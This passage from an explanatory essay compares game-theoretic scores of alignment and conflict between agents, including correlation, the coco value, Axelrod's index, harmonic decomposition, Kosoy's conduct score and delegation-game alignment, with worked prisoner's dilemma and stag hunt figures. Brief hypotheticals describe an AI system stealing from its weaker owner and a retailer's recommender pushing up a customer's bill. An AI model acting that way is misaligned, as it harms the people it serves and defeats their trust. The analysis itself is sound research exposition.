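*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), their longer paper, shows how much side payments can matter with an even simpler game, in which only the first player has a choice. Declining gives each player $0, while making a sacrifice costs the first player $1 and gains the second $3. The correlation is −1, because one payoff rises whenever the other falls. If we measured the first player's payoff in units of a third of a dollar, the payoffs would also add up to zero in both outcomes, so the game is pure opposition by the definition used for the ten coins. Yet the coco value is $1 each, because the first player makes the sacrifice and the second pays $2 for it. When the players can pay each other, their payoffs have to be measured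 on the same scale, since one receives exactly the dollars the other gives up. On that scale, the sacrifice creates $2 that they can share.

In the prisoner's dilemma the coco value is (3, 3), and in the stag hunt it is (4, 4). Neither player pays the other, because both games are symmetric and the zero-sum part is worth 0. These figures show what remains of the conflict once the players can make enforceable deals, not how far their goals agree. Listing the stag twice wouldn't change them, because Kalai and Kalai require that adding a strategy equivalent to a mixture of existing ones leave the value unchanged.

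The method makes the strong assumptions that the players can make binding agreements and side payments, and that each values an uncertain sum of money at its average. The coco value is also restricted to two players, because the guaranteed value of a zero-sum game has no direct equivalent in larger groups. However, *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) develops a value for any number of players that matches the coco value when there are two.

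### Comparing each agent's best outcome with what both can have

Correlation and the common share both average over good and bad outcomes, so the stag hunt scores in the middle of the scale. Another group of scores starts from what each player most wants.

In *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, the starting point is a pair of inequalities. The total payoff from any outcome is at most the highest total the game offers. That highest total is at most the sum of each player's own best payoff. When both prisoners defect, the three figures are

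2 ≤ 6 ≤ 10

When both hunters hunt hare, they are

6 ≤ 8 ≤ 8

The first gap is what the players lose by failing to reach the best total. The second arises when no single outcome gives both players their favourite result, and the write-up uses it as a measure of misalignment. This second gap is 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0 in the stag hunt. It is always 0 in a common-interest game. In a constant-sum game the first gap is always 0, because every outcome gives the same total.

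This score gives the stag hunt the result one would expect, given that the hunters share a best outcome. Unlike correlation, it also separates the hunters' goals from their success in coordinating. However, it depends only on the best outcomes, so disagreements about worse ones, such as who should hunt hare alone, do not affect it. It also requires common units because it adds the players' payoffs.

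Axelrod's index of conflict also starts from each player's best payoff, but because it is a ratio of areas, changing the units of one player's payoffs does not affect it. For the two bargainers with agreements worth (4, 3) and (3, 4) and a deadlock worth (1, 2), the index was 2/3 with the extra strategies included and 1/6 without them. If the players can also settle by lottery, they can reach every point on the line between the two agreements, which halves the unattainable area and lowers the index from 1/6 to 1/12.

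Applying the index to the running games requires a no-agreement payoff. Hausken uses the payoff a player can still get when the other tries to minimise it. In the stag hunt this is 3, because anyone can catch a hare alone. The demands then fill the square from (3, 3) to (4, 4), and the joint stag hunt satisfies all of them, so the index is 0. In the prisoner's dilemma a player can always secure 1 by defecting, so the demands fill the square from (1, 1) to (5, 5), which has an area of 16. Mutual cooperation covers an area of 4, and no other outcome gives both players more than 1, so the index is 12/16 = 0.75. Allowing lotteries over the outcomes lowers the index to 0.58.

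Axelrod expected the index to help predict how players behave, as well as describe what they want. He argued that, other things being equal, more conflict of interest makes "conflictful behavior" more probable. Hausken objects that Axelrod never defined such behaviour for social situations in general, and that the prediction fails in some cases where the term's meaning is clear.

Suppose deadlock gives the bargainers (1, 3) instead of (1, 2). The second bargainer now gets at least 3 by holding out, as much as from the less favourable agreement. The first bargainer should realise this and give in, and the two settle on (3, 4) without a fight. Yet Axelrod's index doubles from 1/6 to 1/3, because the second bargainer has less to gain over deadlock, which shrinks the rectangle, and the unattainable corner takes up a larger share of it.

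Hausken's own index uses the four differences described earlier. A player's incentive to be stubborn is the gain from the preferred agreement multiplied by the opponent's loss from deadlock. With the original deadlock of (1, 2), the incentives are 1 × 1 = 1 for the first player and 1 × 2 = 2 for the second. Their shares of the total are 1/3 and 2/3, and the index is four times the product of these shares, or 8/9. With the deadlock at (1, 3), the first player's incentive is 1 × 0 = 0, so the index drops to 0.

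In any symmetric dispute, the shares are 1/2 each and the index is at its maximum of 1, however little is at stake. Hausken accepts this, and says that two equally stubborn players are in full-scale conflict whether they disagree over a penny or a trillion dollars. The index may be a fair measure of how hard it is to predict who will give in, but it is a poor guide to how much the conflict matters. It also doesn't apply to the running games, because it requires two equilibria that the players rank in opposite ways. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, and in the stag hunt both hunters prefer the same equilibrium.

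Still, the objection to Axelrod's prediction is sound. In an earlier paper with Matthias Mohr, *Conflict, interest and strategy* (1996), Hausken makes the same argument with a measure based on the risks players will run. Hausken and Mohr find that players who put more weight on future payoffs are more inclined to challenge each other. Two pairs of bargainers could therefore have identical preferences over today's outcomes but behave differently because one pair is more patient.

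### Separating incentives from side effects

Two zero-sum games can lead to very different behaviour even though both have a correlation of −1 and a common share of 0%. In one, each of two players may take a coin from the other. Both do, and play settles there. In the other, matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and Row wins a coin from Column if the pennies match but loses one if they don't. Whoever is losing would do better by switching, so the players never settle.

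In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) split games into components. They first set aside the part of each player's payoff that depends only on what the others do, which they call the nonstrategic part. It may matter a great deal to the player, but it has no bearing on the player's own choice.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Row's two possible payoffs average 4 when Column cooperates and 0.5 when Column defects. Subtracting these averages from Row's payoffs, and doing the same for Column, leaves:

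| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | −1, −1 | −0.5, 1 |
| **Row defects** | 1, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The incentives are unchanged, so both agents still defect. But mutual defection is now on the Pareto frontier and mutual cooperation is worse for both, so the game is no longer a dilemma. The correlation has risen from −0.69 to 0.1. The original game was a dilemma because of its partner control of 3.5, which the subtraction removed. Candogan and colleagues say that the nonstrategic part strongly affects how good the equilibria are without changing where they are.

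They then split what remains into a potential part and a harmonic part. A game has no harmonic part if a single function, the potential, tracks every player's incentives: whenever one player changes strategy, that player's gain equals the change in the potential. In a two-by-two game there is a quick test. Go around the four cells, changing one player's strategy at a time, and add up the gains of whoever moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, starting from mutual cooperation:

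| Move | Gain to the player who moves |
|---|---|
| Row switches to defection | +2 |
| Column switches to defection | +1 |
| Row switches back to cooperation | −1 |
| Column switches back to cooperation | −2 |

The total is 0, so the harmonic part is 0. For the stag hunt, the gains are −1, +3, −3 and +1, which also add up to 0. In matching pennies, the player who moves gains 2 at every step if we go around in the right direction, so the total is 8. That game is purely harmonic, and players who follow their incentives keep cycling through the same outcomes. The game of taking coins has no harmonic part, although it is zero-sum.

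Candogan and colleagues describe the potential part as the interactions that one could represent as a common-interest game, and the harmonic part as the conflict between the players' interests. In a potential game, the players act as if they were jointly maximising a shared function, but that function can be highest at an outcome that is worse for both of them than another. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is highest when both defect. In the stag hunt, one version of it is 3 when both hunt hare, 1 when both hunt stag and 0 otherwise, so it is highest at the equilibrium that both hunters like less.

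The size of the harmonic part is therefore better for predicting whether agents will settle down than whether they will be content with the result. In *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) turned the decomposition into a score of how close a game is to having a potential. They ran simple learning algorithms, like those firms use to set prices and place bids, on random games and on economic ones. In the random games, play rarely converged when the score was below 0.4 and mostly did when it was above 0.6. The average score fell as they added players or actions.

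One of the economic games was the all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only the highest wins. When the bidders knew each other's valuations, it scored very low and learning didn't converge. First-price and second-price auctions scored much higher, and learning converged. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt get the top score because both are potential games. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that the players reliably learn to defect.

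The decomposition requires both players' payoffs to be in the same units. This is easy to overlook because changing the units of one player's payoffs doesn't change how either player would act. If we multiply Column's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by ten, the gains around the four cells become +2, +10, −1 and −20. They add up to −9 instead of zero, so the game now has a harmonic part.

A participant in the discussion Turner started suggested a cruder score that needs no units. For each action the opponent could take, each player marks the cell that is best for them. The score is the fraction of marked cells that both players marked, which is one in three for the prisoner's dilemma and 100% for the stag hunt. But neither player would want to move alone from a cell that both marked, so the method amounts to counting Nash equilibria. Two friends who want to meet but prefer different cafés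 would still score 100%.

### Scoring what an agent does

All of these scores describe a game or its payoffs. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, answered Turner with a score for what one player does to another. Hold A's strategy fixed and look at the range of payoffs that B could have given A. The score is

(A's payoff − the worst B could have given A) / (the best B could have given A − the worst)

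The score is 1 if B gave A the highest payoff it could and 0 if it gave A the lowest. In the prisoner's dilemma, let A be Row and B be Column. If both cooperate, Row gets 3 and Column could have cut that to 0, so Column scores (3 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 1. If both defect, Row gets 1 when Column could have given it 5 by cooperating, so Column scores 0. If Row cooperates and Column cooperates with a probability of 70%, Row's expected payoff is 2.1 and Column scores 0.7.

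The two players can have different scores in the same outcome. When Row cooperates and Column defects, Row scores 1 and Column scores 0. Several participants wanted this, because it seems wrong to give a single shared score to someone who always helps and someone who always takes advantage. The two players' payoffs also don't need common units, since the score doesn't use B's payoffs, and changing the scale or zero point of A's payoffs leaves the ratio unchanged.

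In the stag hunt, Column scores 1 for joining Row in hunting stag, because Row gets 4 and could have got 0. But when both hunt hare, Row would have got 3 whatever Column did. Row's best and worst payoffs are equal, so the formula divides zero by zero and the score is undefined. Turner suggested counting such cases as 1, because B has no way to act against A's interests. Kosoy preferred to leave them undefined, because one could equally well describe B as completely opposed to A. Kosoy's choice seems better here, because when Row hunts hare, Column's action gives no evidence about whether Column would help Row.

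The formula doesn't include B's goals, so B can score 1 even in a zero-sum game by choosing what is best for A. To account for B's goals, Kosoy proposed adding an assumption about how B chooses, such as a best response to A or a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, a best-responding B always defects and scores 0 whatever A does. In the stag hunt, a best-responding B scores 1 if A hunts stag, but the score is undefined if A hunts hare. The score is also undefined at the equilibrium of matching pennies, where both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, because B's choice then makes no difference to A on average. Kosoy's remedy was to let B choose after seeing A's strategy.

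Turner provisionally accepted the score as a solution, but another participant replied that it solved a different problem. The score measures how favourable one action is to A, whereas people who call an agent aligned usually mean that it would act in A's interests over a wide range of situations. Even if one treated everything B ever does as a single strategy in one enormous game, a high score would mean little more than that B's conduct as a whole turned out well for A.

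The objection is persuasive if alignment is a property of goals, because a prisoner who cooperates only out of fear of revenge gets the same score of 1 as one who cooperates out of friendship. The score is well suited to the narrower task of judging conduct, which may be what matters to the person affected.

A third proposal from the discussion is meant to stay closer to B's incentives. It assumes that A moves second and responds in its own interest, then ranks B's options by how well A would do, ranks them again by how well B would do, and compares the rankings. In the prisoner's dilemma, if Column (B) cooperates, Row (A) defects and gets 5 while Column gets 0. If Column defects, so does Row, and each gets 1. Column's cooperation is better for Row but worse for Column, so the rankings are opposite and the score is −1. In the stag hunt, hunting stag leads to 4 each and hunting hare leads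 to 3 each, so the rankings match and the score is 1.

The ranking method's proposer gave an example of why the score shouldn't depend on what B actually does. Suppose B is an AI system, and it and its weaker owner can each steal from the other. If the AI steals, it gains 2 and the owner loses 10. If the owner steals, the AI retaliates and the owner loses 100. So the AI steals and the owner doesn't. Now suppose the owner becomes as powerful as the AI, so that the owner would gain 2 by stealing and the AI would lose 10. The two are now in a prisoner's dilemma, and if both reason in a way that leads to cooperation in such games, the AI stops stealing. A score based on the AI's conduct would jump from 0 to 1, although only the owner's power has changed. The ranking method gives −1 both times. But it uses only the order of B's options, so it treats a trivial difference in payoffs like an enormous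 one.

Another participant proposed scoring the total payoff on a scale from 0, the lowest total in the table, to 1, the sum of the players' individual best payoffs. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma then gets (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.5 and mutual defection gets 0. Hunting stag together gets 1, and hunting hare together gets (6 − 3)/(8 − 3) = 0.6, so this method gives a score where Kosoy's does not. But adding payoffs requires them to be in common units, and a low score can come from opposed goals or from poor coordination. The 0.6 comes entirely from poor coordination, because both hunters could have had their best payoff.

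### The scores compared

Methods that average over all four outcomes give the stag hunt a middling score, while methods that use only each player's best payoff give it a perfect one. Choosing a method therefore means deciding whether the hunters' disagreement over the worse outcomes should count.

| Score | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Needs common units? | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
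| Payoff correlation | −0.69 | 0 | No | Checking whether payoffs rise and fall together over a chosen set of outcomes |
| Common share | 15% | 50% | Yes | The same, when payoffs are in money or another shared unit |
| Coco value | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Yes | Working out a binding deal with side payments |
| Sum of individual bests minus best total | 4 | 0 | Yes | Checking whether both agents can have their favourite result |
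| Axelrod's index | 0.75 | 0 | No | Describing how far two bargainers' demands exceed what they can both get |
| Harmonic part | None | None | Yes | Predicting whether agents that keep adjusting to each other will settle |
| Kosoy's score | 1 if both cooperate, 0 if both defect | 1 if both hunt stag, undefined if both hunt hare | No | Judging how well one agent's conduct serves another |

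## Scoring agreement in a group and across several issues

The scores above compare two players. Averaging the scores of every pair extends them to a larger group, but pairwise scores constrain one another, and even a complete list of them leaves out things that matter to the group.

### Why pairwise scores do not add up

Ana and Ben can want exactly opposite things. If Cleo also wants the opposite of what Ben wants, she wants the same as Ana. Three agents therefore can't all be fully opposed to one another, and the larger the group, the less opposed its members can all be.

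To see how tight, rescale the utilities of n agents so that each agent's have a variance of 1, which leaves the correlations unchanged. The variance of the agents' total is the sum of their variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are n variances of 1 and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so if r is the average correlation,

variance of the total = n + n(n − 1) × r

A variance can't be negative, so r is at least

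−1/(n − 1)

The lowest possible average is −1 for two agents, −0.5 for three and −0.1 for eleven.

A group reaches this limit when its rescaled total is the same in every outcome. The blog post *How negatively correlated can a collection of random variables be?* gives the example of a stick broken at random into three pieces. A longer first piece leaves less for the other two, and each pair of lengths has a correlation of −0.5. The same is true of three heirs dividing an estate if each wants as much as possible and the possible divisions are symmetric among the heirs.

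An average of −0.1 therefore means that the goals are nearly unrelated if there are two agents, but that they conflict as much as possible if there are eleven. To compare groups of different sizes, we can convert the average r among n agents to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, which is 0 at the lower limit and 1 when everyone agrees. Statisticians use the same conversion to measure how closely a panel of judges agrees on a ranking.

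Averaging the correlations loses information about individual pairs, and converting the average doesn't restore it. Suppose four people form two camps of two, and each person fully agrees with their campmate and fully opposes the other two people. Two pairs have a correlation of 1 and four have a correlation of −1, so the average is −1/3. Four heirs dividing an estate also have an average correlation of −1/3, although none of them has an ally.

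The full list of correlations may also not show whether everybody can be satisfied. Suppose three business partners have four plans to choose from. Three of the plans each satisfy a different pair of partners, and the fourth satisfies nobody. Each partner likes half of the plans and any two partners both like a quarter of them, so every correlation is 0. Suppose instead that three plans each satisfy a different partner and the fourth satisfies all of them. Every correlation is still 0, but now the partners have a plan they all like.

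### Agents that act for other people

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood study groups in which each person (a principal) delegates decisions to an agent, such as an AI system, and the agents interact with one another. They use one measure for how closely an agent's goals match its principal's and another for how closely the agents' goals match one another.

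In its running example, two self-driving cars each choose between the motorway and a beachfront road. A car gets 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beachfront, minus 3 or 2 respectively if both cars choose the same road and cause congestion. The passengers have preferences of their own:

| First car's road, second car's road | First car | First passenger | Second car | Second passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
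| Motorway, motorway | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Motorway, beachfront | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Beachfront, motorway | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Before comparing two utility functions, we have to remove the arbitrary shift and scale of each. The normalised version of a utility function u is

(u − c) / m(u − c)

Here c is a central value of the function, such as its average or midpoint, and m measures the size of what remains after subtracting it. If every outcome is worth the same to an agent, its normalised utility is 0 throughout. The individual alignment of an agent with its principal is

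1 − ½ × m(principal's normalised utility − agent's normalised utility)

The worked example takes c as the midpoint of the payoffs, although the printed formula gives half the range, and m as the largest absolute value. The midpoint is 3 for both cars and both passengers. In the order of the table, the first car's normalised utilities are 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and its passenger's are −1, 0, 1 and 0. They differ most in the third row, by 4/3, so the first car's individual alignment is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The second car and its passenger differ by at most 1/3, so the second car's individual alignment is 1 − 1/6 = 5/6.

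Using the largest absolute value keeps the arithmetic simple, but it can give the lowest score to preferences that aren't opposite. Suppose someone values three outcomes at −1, 0 and 1. The opposite preferences are 1, 0 and −1, and the largest difference is 2. The largest difference from 1, 1 and −1 is also 2, although those preferences aren't the opposite of the original ones. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood therefore require a measure of size that rules out such ties (a "strictly convex norm"), and in their experiments they use one based on squares.

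If c is the average and m is the root mean square, the distance between two normalised functions is √(2 − 2ρ), where ρ is their correlation. Individual alignment is then the correlation expressed on a different scale. Opposite preferences score 0 and identical ones score 1. A correlation of 0 scores 0.29 and a correlation of 0.5 scores 0.5, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that the preferences are unrelated.

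Individual alignment also assumes one agent per principal. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) instead scores a whole committee of AI agents against a single user. Its experiments used committees of up to five or six agents. A lower misalignment score strongly predicted a better result for the user in the worst equilibrium, and adding agents improved that result. Someone who consults several agents therefore can't judge the group by scoring each member separately.

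### Collective alignment

To score the agents against one another, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood compare each with an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's overall welfare. An agent's strength of preference is the size of its utilities after subtracting c but before dividing by m. To get overall welfare on a comparable scale, we add up the agents' centred utilities and divide by their total strength. Collective alignment is then

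1 − the average of the agents' distances from overall welfare, weighted by strength

For the two cars, with the midpoint and the largest absolute value, each distance is 2/3 and collective alignment is 1/3.

We can do the same for the prisoner's dilemma with the average and the root mean square. Each player's payoffs average 2.25 and have a strength of √(14.75/4) = 1.92. Subtracting the average and dividing by the strength gives:

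| Outcome | Row | Column | Overall welfare | Row minus welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Only Column defects | −1.17 | 1.43 | 0.13 | −1.30 |
| Only Row defects | 1.43 | −1.17 | 0.13 | 1.30 |
| Both defect | −0.65 | −0.65 | −0.65 | 0 |

The root mean square of the last column is 0.92. The column player is equally far from overall welfare, so collective alignment is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08. The stag hunt scores 0.29, as does any game between two equally strong players whose payoffs are uncorrelated.

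Weighting agents by strength makes the score depend on the units of their payoffs. If we multiply Column's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by ten, collective alignment jumps from 0.08 to 0.70. Column's utility now makes up most of overall welfare, so the two are closely aligned. Row's utility is far from overall welfare, but Row has only one eleventh of the weight. An analyst who can't justify a common scale should give all the agents equal strength and say so.

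The three researchers chose their definitions to meet five requirements:

1. Alignment and capability, both of single agents and of the group, can occur in any combination.
2. Two players score 1 only if their preferences are identical and 0 only if they are opposite. A group scores 1 only if all its members have identical preferences.
3. Agents with perfect capabilities achieve the highest total welfare open to them. If each also shares its principal's preferences, the principals achieve their highest total too.
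4. A group with perfect collective alignment can give every member their favourite outcome at once.
5. Rewriting the utility functions without changing anyone's preferences leaves the individual scores unchanged. The collective scores stay the same as long as the ranking of outcomes by total welfare does.

The definitions meet the second half of the third requirement only if the agents' strengths of preference are in the same proportion as their principals'. Otherwise, perfectly capable and aligned agents are guaranteed only to reach the principals' Pareto frontier. In the road example, the two cars have equally strong preferences, but the second passenger's preferences are three times as strong as the first's. So even if both cars came to share their passengers' preferences, they might give the first passenger's wishes too much weight.

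The converse of the fourth requirement doesn't hold. Both hunters in the stag hunt can get their favourite outcome, yet their collective alignment is only 0.29.

The first requirement is why the alignment scores leave out skill. A car might take the wrong road because its goals differ from its passenger's, or because it can't work out which road is better. Fixing the first problem requires changing the car's goals, while fixing the second requires better planning. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood considered giving weight only to outcomes the agents would reach in equilibrium, but that would bring skill back into the score. They therefore generally give every outcome some weight.

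Individual capability measures where an agent's payoff falls between the worst and the best it could have got, given what the others did. Collective capability measures how far the group gets from its worst equilibrium towards the highest possible total payoff, with an allowance for individual mistakes. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both defect each have an individual capability of 1, since neither could do better by changing only their own choice, but their collective capability is 0. Training each player to pursue their own goals better therefore wouldn't help the group.

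### The chance that two agents' goals conflict

All these scores require a utility for every agent in every outcome. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, need much less. They adapted a model of public controversy so that it covers goals instead of opinions, and AI systems as well as people. For each issue (they say "problem area"), the model uses:

- the goal each agent holds, if any
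- a conflict value for each pair of goals, from 0 if they are compatible to 1 if they exclude each other
- a weight from 0 to 1 for how much each agent cares about the issue

Without weights, misalignment on an issue is the probability that two different agents drawn at random hold incompatible goals. To include importance, we multiply each pair's conflict value by the geometric mean of the two agents' weights, √(w₁ × w₂). We average the results over all pairs and then over all issues to get the overall score.

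One of their cases involves a customer, a retailer and the retailer's AI recommender system. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying (weight 0.6), the retailer wants to move stock (0.7) and the recommender aims for the largest possible bill (1.0). The conflict value is 0.9 between customer and recommender, 0.5 between customer and retailer, and 0.3 between retailer and recommender. The weighted conflicts are

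0.9 × √(0.6 × 1.0) = 0.70

0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.32

0.3 × √(0.7 × 1.0) = 0.25

Their average is 0.42. For groceries, where every conflict value is 0.1, the score is 0.09. The overall score is 0.26, but the separate scores are more useful because they show that the three parties nearly agree about groceries and clash over household goods.

In one of five simulations on artificial populations, Kierans and colleagues randomly gave each agent one of three mutually exclusive goals on each issue. Scores varied widely among small groups but settled at about 2/3 as the population grew, whatever the number of issues. With k goals, the score settled at (k − 1)/k, which is 1/2 for two goals and 3/4 for four.

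In another simulation, they reduced the weight that agents with one of the goals gave to an issue. They report that a weight of zero effectively eliminates misalignment on that issue. This is true if there are only two goals. With four equally common goals, half of the conflicting pairs don't include agents who give the issue no weight, so the misalignment score for that issue falls only from 0.75 to about 0.375.

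They also varied how many agents held each goal, and found that misalignment peaked when the goals were equally common. With two exclusive goals, an even split gives a misalignment score of about 0.5, and a 90–10 split gives about 0.18. They then varied the conflict values, and found that worlds with the same average conflict had similar scores regardless of how the conflict was spread over the issues.

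The simulations are a useful check on what the formula does, but all of these patterns follow from its arithmetic, so they are not evidence that groups with higher scores fight more or achieve less.

### Testing the upper bound by hand

When a population is spread evenly over k exclusive goals, its score can exceed (k − 1)/k, although Kierans and colleagues call this value the "exclusive upper bound", meaning that the score approaches it but never reaches it. For example, nine agents split evenly over three goals form 9 × 8/2 = 36 pairs. The three holders of each goal form three pairs among themselves, so nine pairs agree and 27 conflict. The score is 27/36 = 0.75, which is higher than the claimed bound of 2/3.

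Their appendix gives the correct figure. It proves that the maximum for n agents spread evenly over k exclusive goals is

n(k − 1) / (k(n − 1))

For nine agents and three goals, this is 18/24 = 0.75. It falls to 0.69 for 30 agents and 0.67 for 300, approaching 2/3 from above. The appendix takes this limit of 2/3 as the upper bound, although every finite group split evenly among the goals scores higher.

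The excess arises because no agent can form a pair with itself. Each of the nine agents shares a goal with only two of the other eight, or a quarter, although a third of the whole group holds that goal. The simulations were unlikely to expose the mistake. When agents get their goals at random, any two of them differ with a probability of exactly 2/3, so the average over many runs is 2/3 for groups of any size. The simulation with controlled splits used 1,000 agents, which made the excess tiny.

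The error matters when comparing groups of different sizes. Three people who each hold a different exclusive goal score 1, while 3,000 people divided equally among the same goals score 0.67. To compare them fairly, we can either divide each score by the maximum for its group size or allow the same agent to be drawn twice.

### Cars and pedestrians

Kierans and colleagues' other case is a scenario from CARLA, a driving simulator, in which a self-driving car suddenly encounters a pedestrian. There are eight issues, including collisions, red lights and speed. The researchers took the cars' weights from CARLA's penalties and estimated the pedestrians' weights themselves. Avoiding a collision with a pedestrian has a weight of 0.50 for cars and 0.99 for pedestrians, while keeping to an appropriate speed has weights of 0.30 and 0.01.

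Cars and pedestrians have the same stated goal of avoiding the event on every issue. The model normally gives identical goals a conflict value of 0, but the researchers assume the two sides may disagree about how to avoid the event, so they try different levels of conflict. They then vary the mix of cars and pedestrians in a population of 1,000. Misalignment is highest when the two are equally common, but it stays low even with assumed complete conflict on every issue.

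The reason is that the formula averages over issues. In an even mix with complete conflict, the collision issue alone scores 0.35, but averaging it with seven issues that pedestrians care little about lowers the overall score to 0.11. Adding eight more issues that nobody cares about would halve that score. The researchers didn't require each agent's weights to add up to 1, because they found that requiring this made the scores depend more on the number of issues than on the agents' priorities. Averaging over issues partly restores this dependence on the number of issues.

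The geometric mean causes a more serious problem. If the cars didn't care about hitting pedestrians, their weight on that issue would be 0, and the issue's score would also be 0. Overall misalignment would fall from 0.11 to 0.06, even though the pedestrians would be in greater danger. Kierans and colleagues chose the geometric mean partly to reduce the effect of an issue that matters a lot to one agent and little to another. That may be reasonable for a dispute in which the indifferent side would give way, but it is a bad assumption about a machine whose indifference can cause harm.

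### What the group scores hide

The following groups show how the measures differ. In the restaurant example, each of three friends values their own favourite at 10, a compromise at 9 and the other two friends' favourites at 0. Collective alignment uses the average and the root mean square. All weights and strengths are equal except in the last row.

| Group | Average correlation | Collective alignment | Misalignment by Kierans and colleagues |
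|---|---|---|---|
| Three colleagues compete for one promotion | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Three friends choose a restaurant | −0.10 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 100 residents split 50–50 over a new road | −0.01 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 100 residents split 90–10 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| The same 90–10 split, but each of the ten cares nine times as much | 0.64 | 0 | 0.06 |

The friends could easily agree on the compromise, but the conflict table contains only their goals, which exclude one another. Collective alignment includes the compromise but is still only 0.14, because it counts the compromise as one outcome among four.

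In the last row, the two group measures indicate opposite changes in agreement. Collective alignment falls from 0.64 to 0 because the intense wishes of the ten now cancel out the milder wishes of the 90. The other measure falls from 0.18 to 0.06, which means less conflict. It needs weights between 0 and 1, so the ten keep a weight of 1 and the 90 drop to 1/9, which reduces the weight on every conflicting pair.

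The conflict table also doesn't distinguish help from independence. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out differences in power and ways one goal might support another. Two people carrying a piano together and two strangers drinking from a large lake would both score 0. The table also can't represent a relation like the one between the theatre and the café, because its conflict values are the same in both directions. But an analyst can fill it in for thousands of agents, whereas measuring collective alignment requires finding or estimating each agent's utility function.

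Both approaches can hide a small bloc in total conflict with everybody else. In the 90–10 split with equal weights, the misalignment of 0.18 is low because most residents face little conflict. Each member of the majority conflicts with 10 of the other 99 residents, while each member of the minority conflicts with 90 of them, or 91%. Collective alignment has the same weakness, because each member of the majority is at a distance of 0.2 from overall welfare and each member of the minority is at 1.8. Both calculations produce a figure for each agent before averaging, so an analyst can report the worst-placed members alongside the average without further calculation.

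## Estimating the relation from what agents do and say

Almost all of the scores above start from a table of payoffs. An analyst without one must reconstruct it from what the agents do or say, and both kinds of evidence can be misleading.

### Why behaviour does not reveal the relation

Ana and Ben each sell food from a van in the same village square. Every day for a month, both arrive in the morning, get in each other's way and serve two customers each. An observer might conclude that they are rivals, and they could be. Suppose both sell soup to the same four people, who buy from whichever van comes first:

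| | Ben comes in the morning | Ben comes in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana comes in the morning** | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **Ana comes in the afternoon** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

This game is constant-sum, and the morning is better for each of them whatever the other does. But suppose Ben sells cake instead. All four customers would buy from both vans, if the two vans didn't block the square by coming at the same time:

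| | Ben comes in the morning | Ben comes in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana comes in the morning** | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Ana comes in the afternoon** | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |

Now they rank all the outcomes identically, and the correlation between their payoffs is 1, compared with −1 in the first game. Both might still come every morning, perhaps because they lack the skill to work out a timetable and keep to it, or because each wrongly believes that the first table applies and that moving to the afternoon would mean losing every customer. The arrivals and sales are the same whether the cause is opposed goals, poor skill or a mistaken belief.

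Another month of the same behaviour wouldn't help, because nobody ever tries the afternoon, but an accident might. If Ben's van breaks down and he arrives at two o'clock, he sells nothing in the first game and serves four customers in the second. That day's sales would show whether the goals conflict. If they don't, the observer could show Ana and Ben the figures and wait. If the two then split the day, a mistaken belief was probably the cause. If they keep selling at the same time, poor skill is more likely.

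We can infer an agent's goals from its choices only if we assume something about its skill. An agent that always picks the best option for some goal behaves exactly like one that always picks the worst option for the opposite goal. No one chooses that badly, but milder versions of the problem are common. For example, an adult who loses at chess to a six-year-old may be bad at chess or may be letting the child win.

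### What an observer can learn from payoffs

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood tested how well an observer with limited data can estimate alignment and capability. They generated 100 random games with 10 to 10,000 outcomes and compared estimates from samples of outcomes with the true values. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability.

The observer in these experiments sees the payoffs to every agent and every principal, as well as what the agents did, which is a great advantage over the observer in the village square. The experiments therefore show how much an observer can learn from a sample of outcomes once the payoffs are visible, but not that anyone can infer goals from choices.

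The observer estimates alignment by calculating the score from the sampled outcomes. As in an opinion poll, the error depends mainly on the sample size and hardly at all on the size of the game. If the true correlation between two agents' payoffs is 0.5 and the payoffs roughly follow a bell curve, the typical error is about 0.15 with 25 random outcomes and 0.04 with 400.

But agents who choose for themselves don't produce random outcomes. The two friends who could meet or send each other 10 coins never send the money, so an observer sees only outcomes in which their payoffs match perfectly.

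Capability is harder to estimate because it compares what an agent achieved with what it could have achieved. Competent agents avoid the bad outcomes, so these never appear in the data. Watching agents only in a group doesn't show how well each would do alone, and watching them alone doesn't show how well they would cooperate. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood therefore assume that the observer sees both, and that no payoff is below zero. Their estimate of an agent's individual capability is the lowest observed value of

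agent's payoff / best payoff it could have got, given what the others did

This formula uses zero in place of the worst possible payoff, which the observer may never see, so even unlimited data gives only an upper bound on the agent's capability. Suppose an agent could get 4, 8 or 10, and is good enough to avoid the 4 but sometimes settles for 8. Its true capability is (8 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 0.67, while the estimate is 8/10 = 0.8. An observer who has only ever seen it get 8 would assume 8 is the best available payoff and estimate 8/8 = 1. The estimate also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the utility function. Adding 90 to every payoff raises the estimate from 0.8 to 0.98, although the agent is no more capable.

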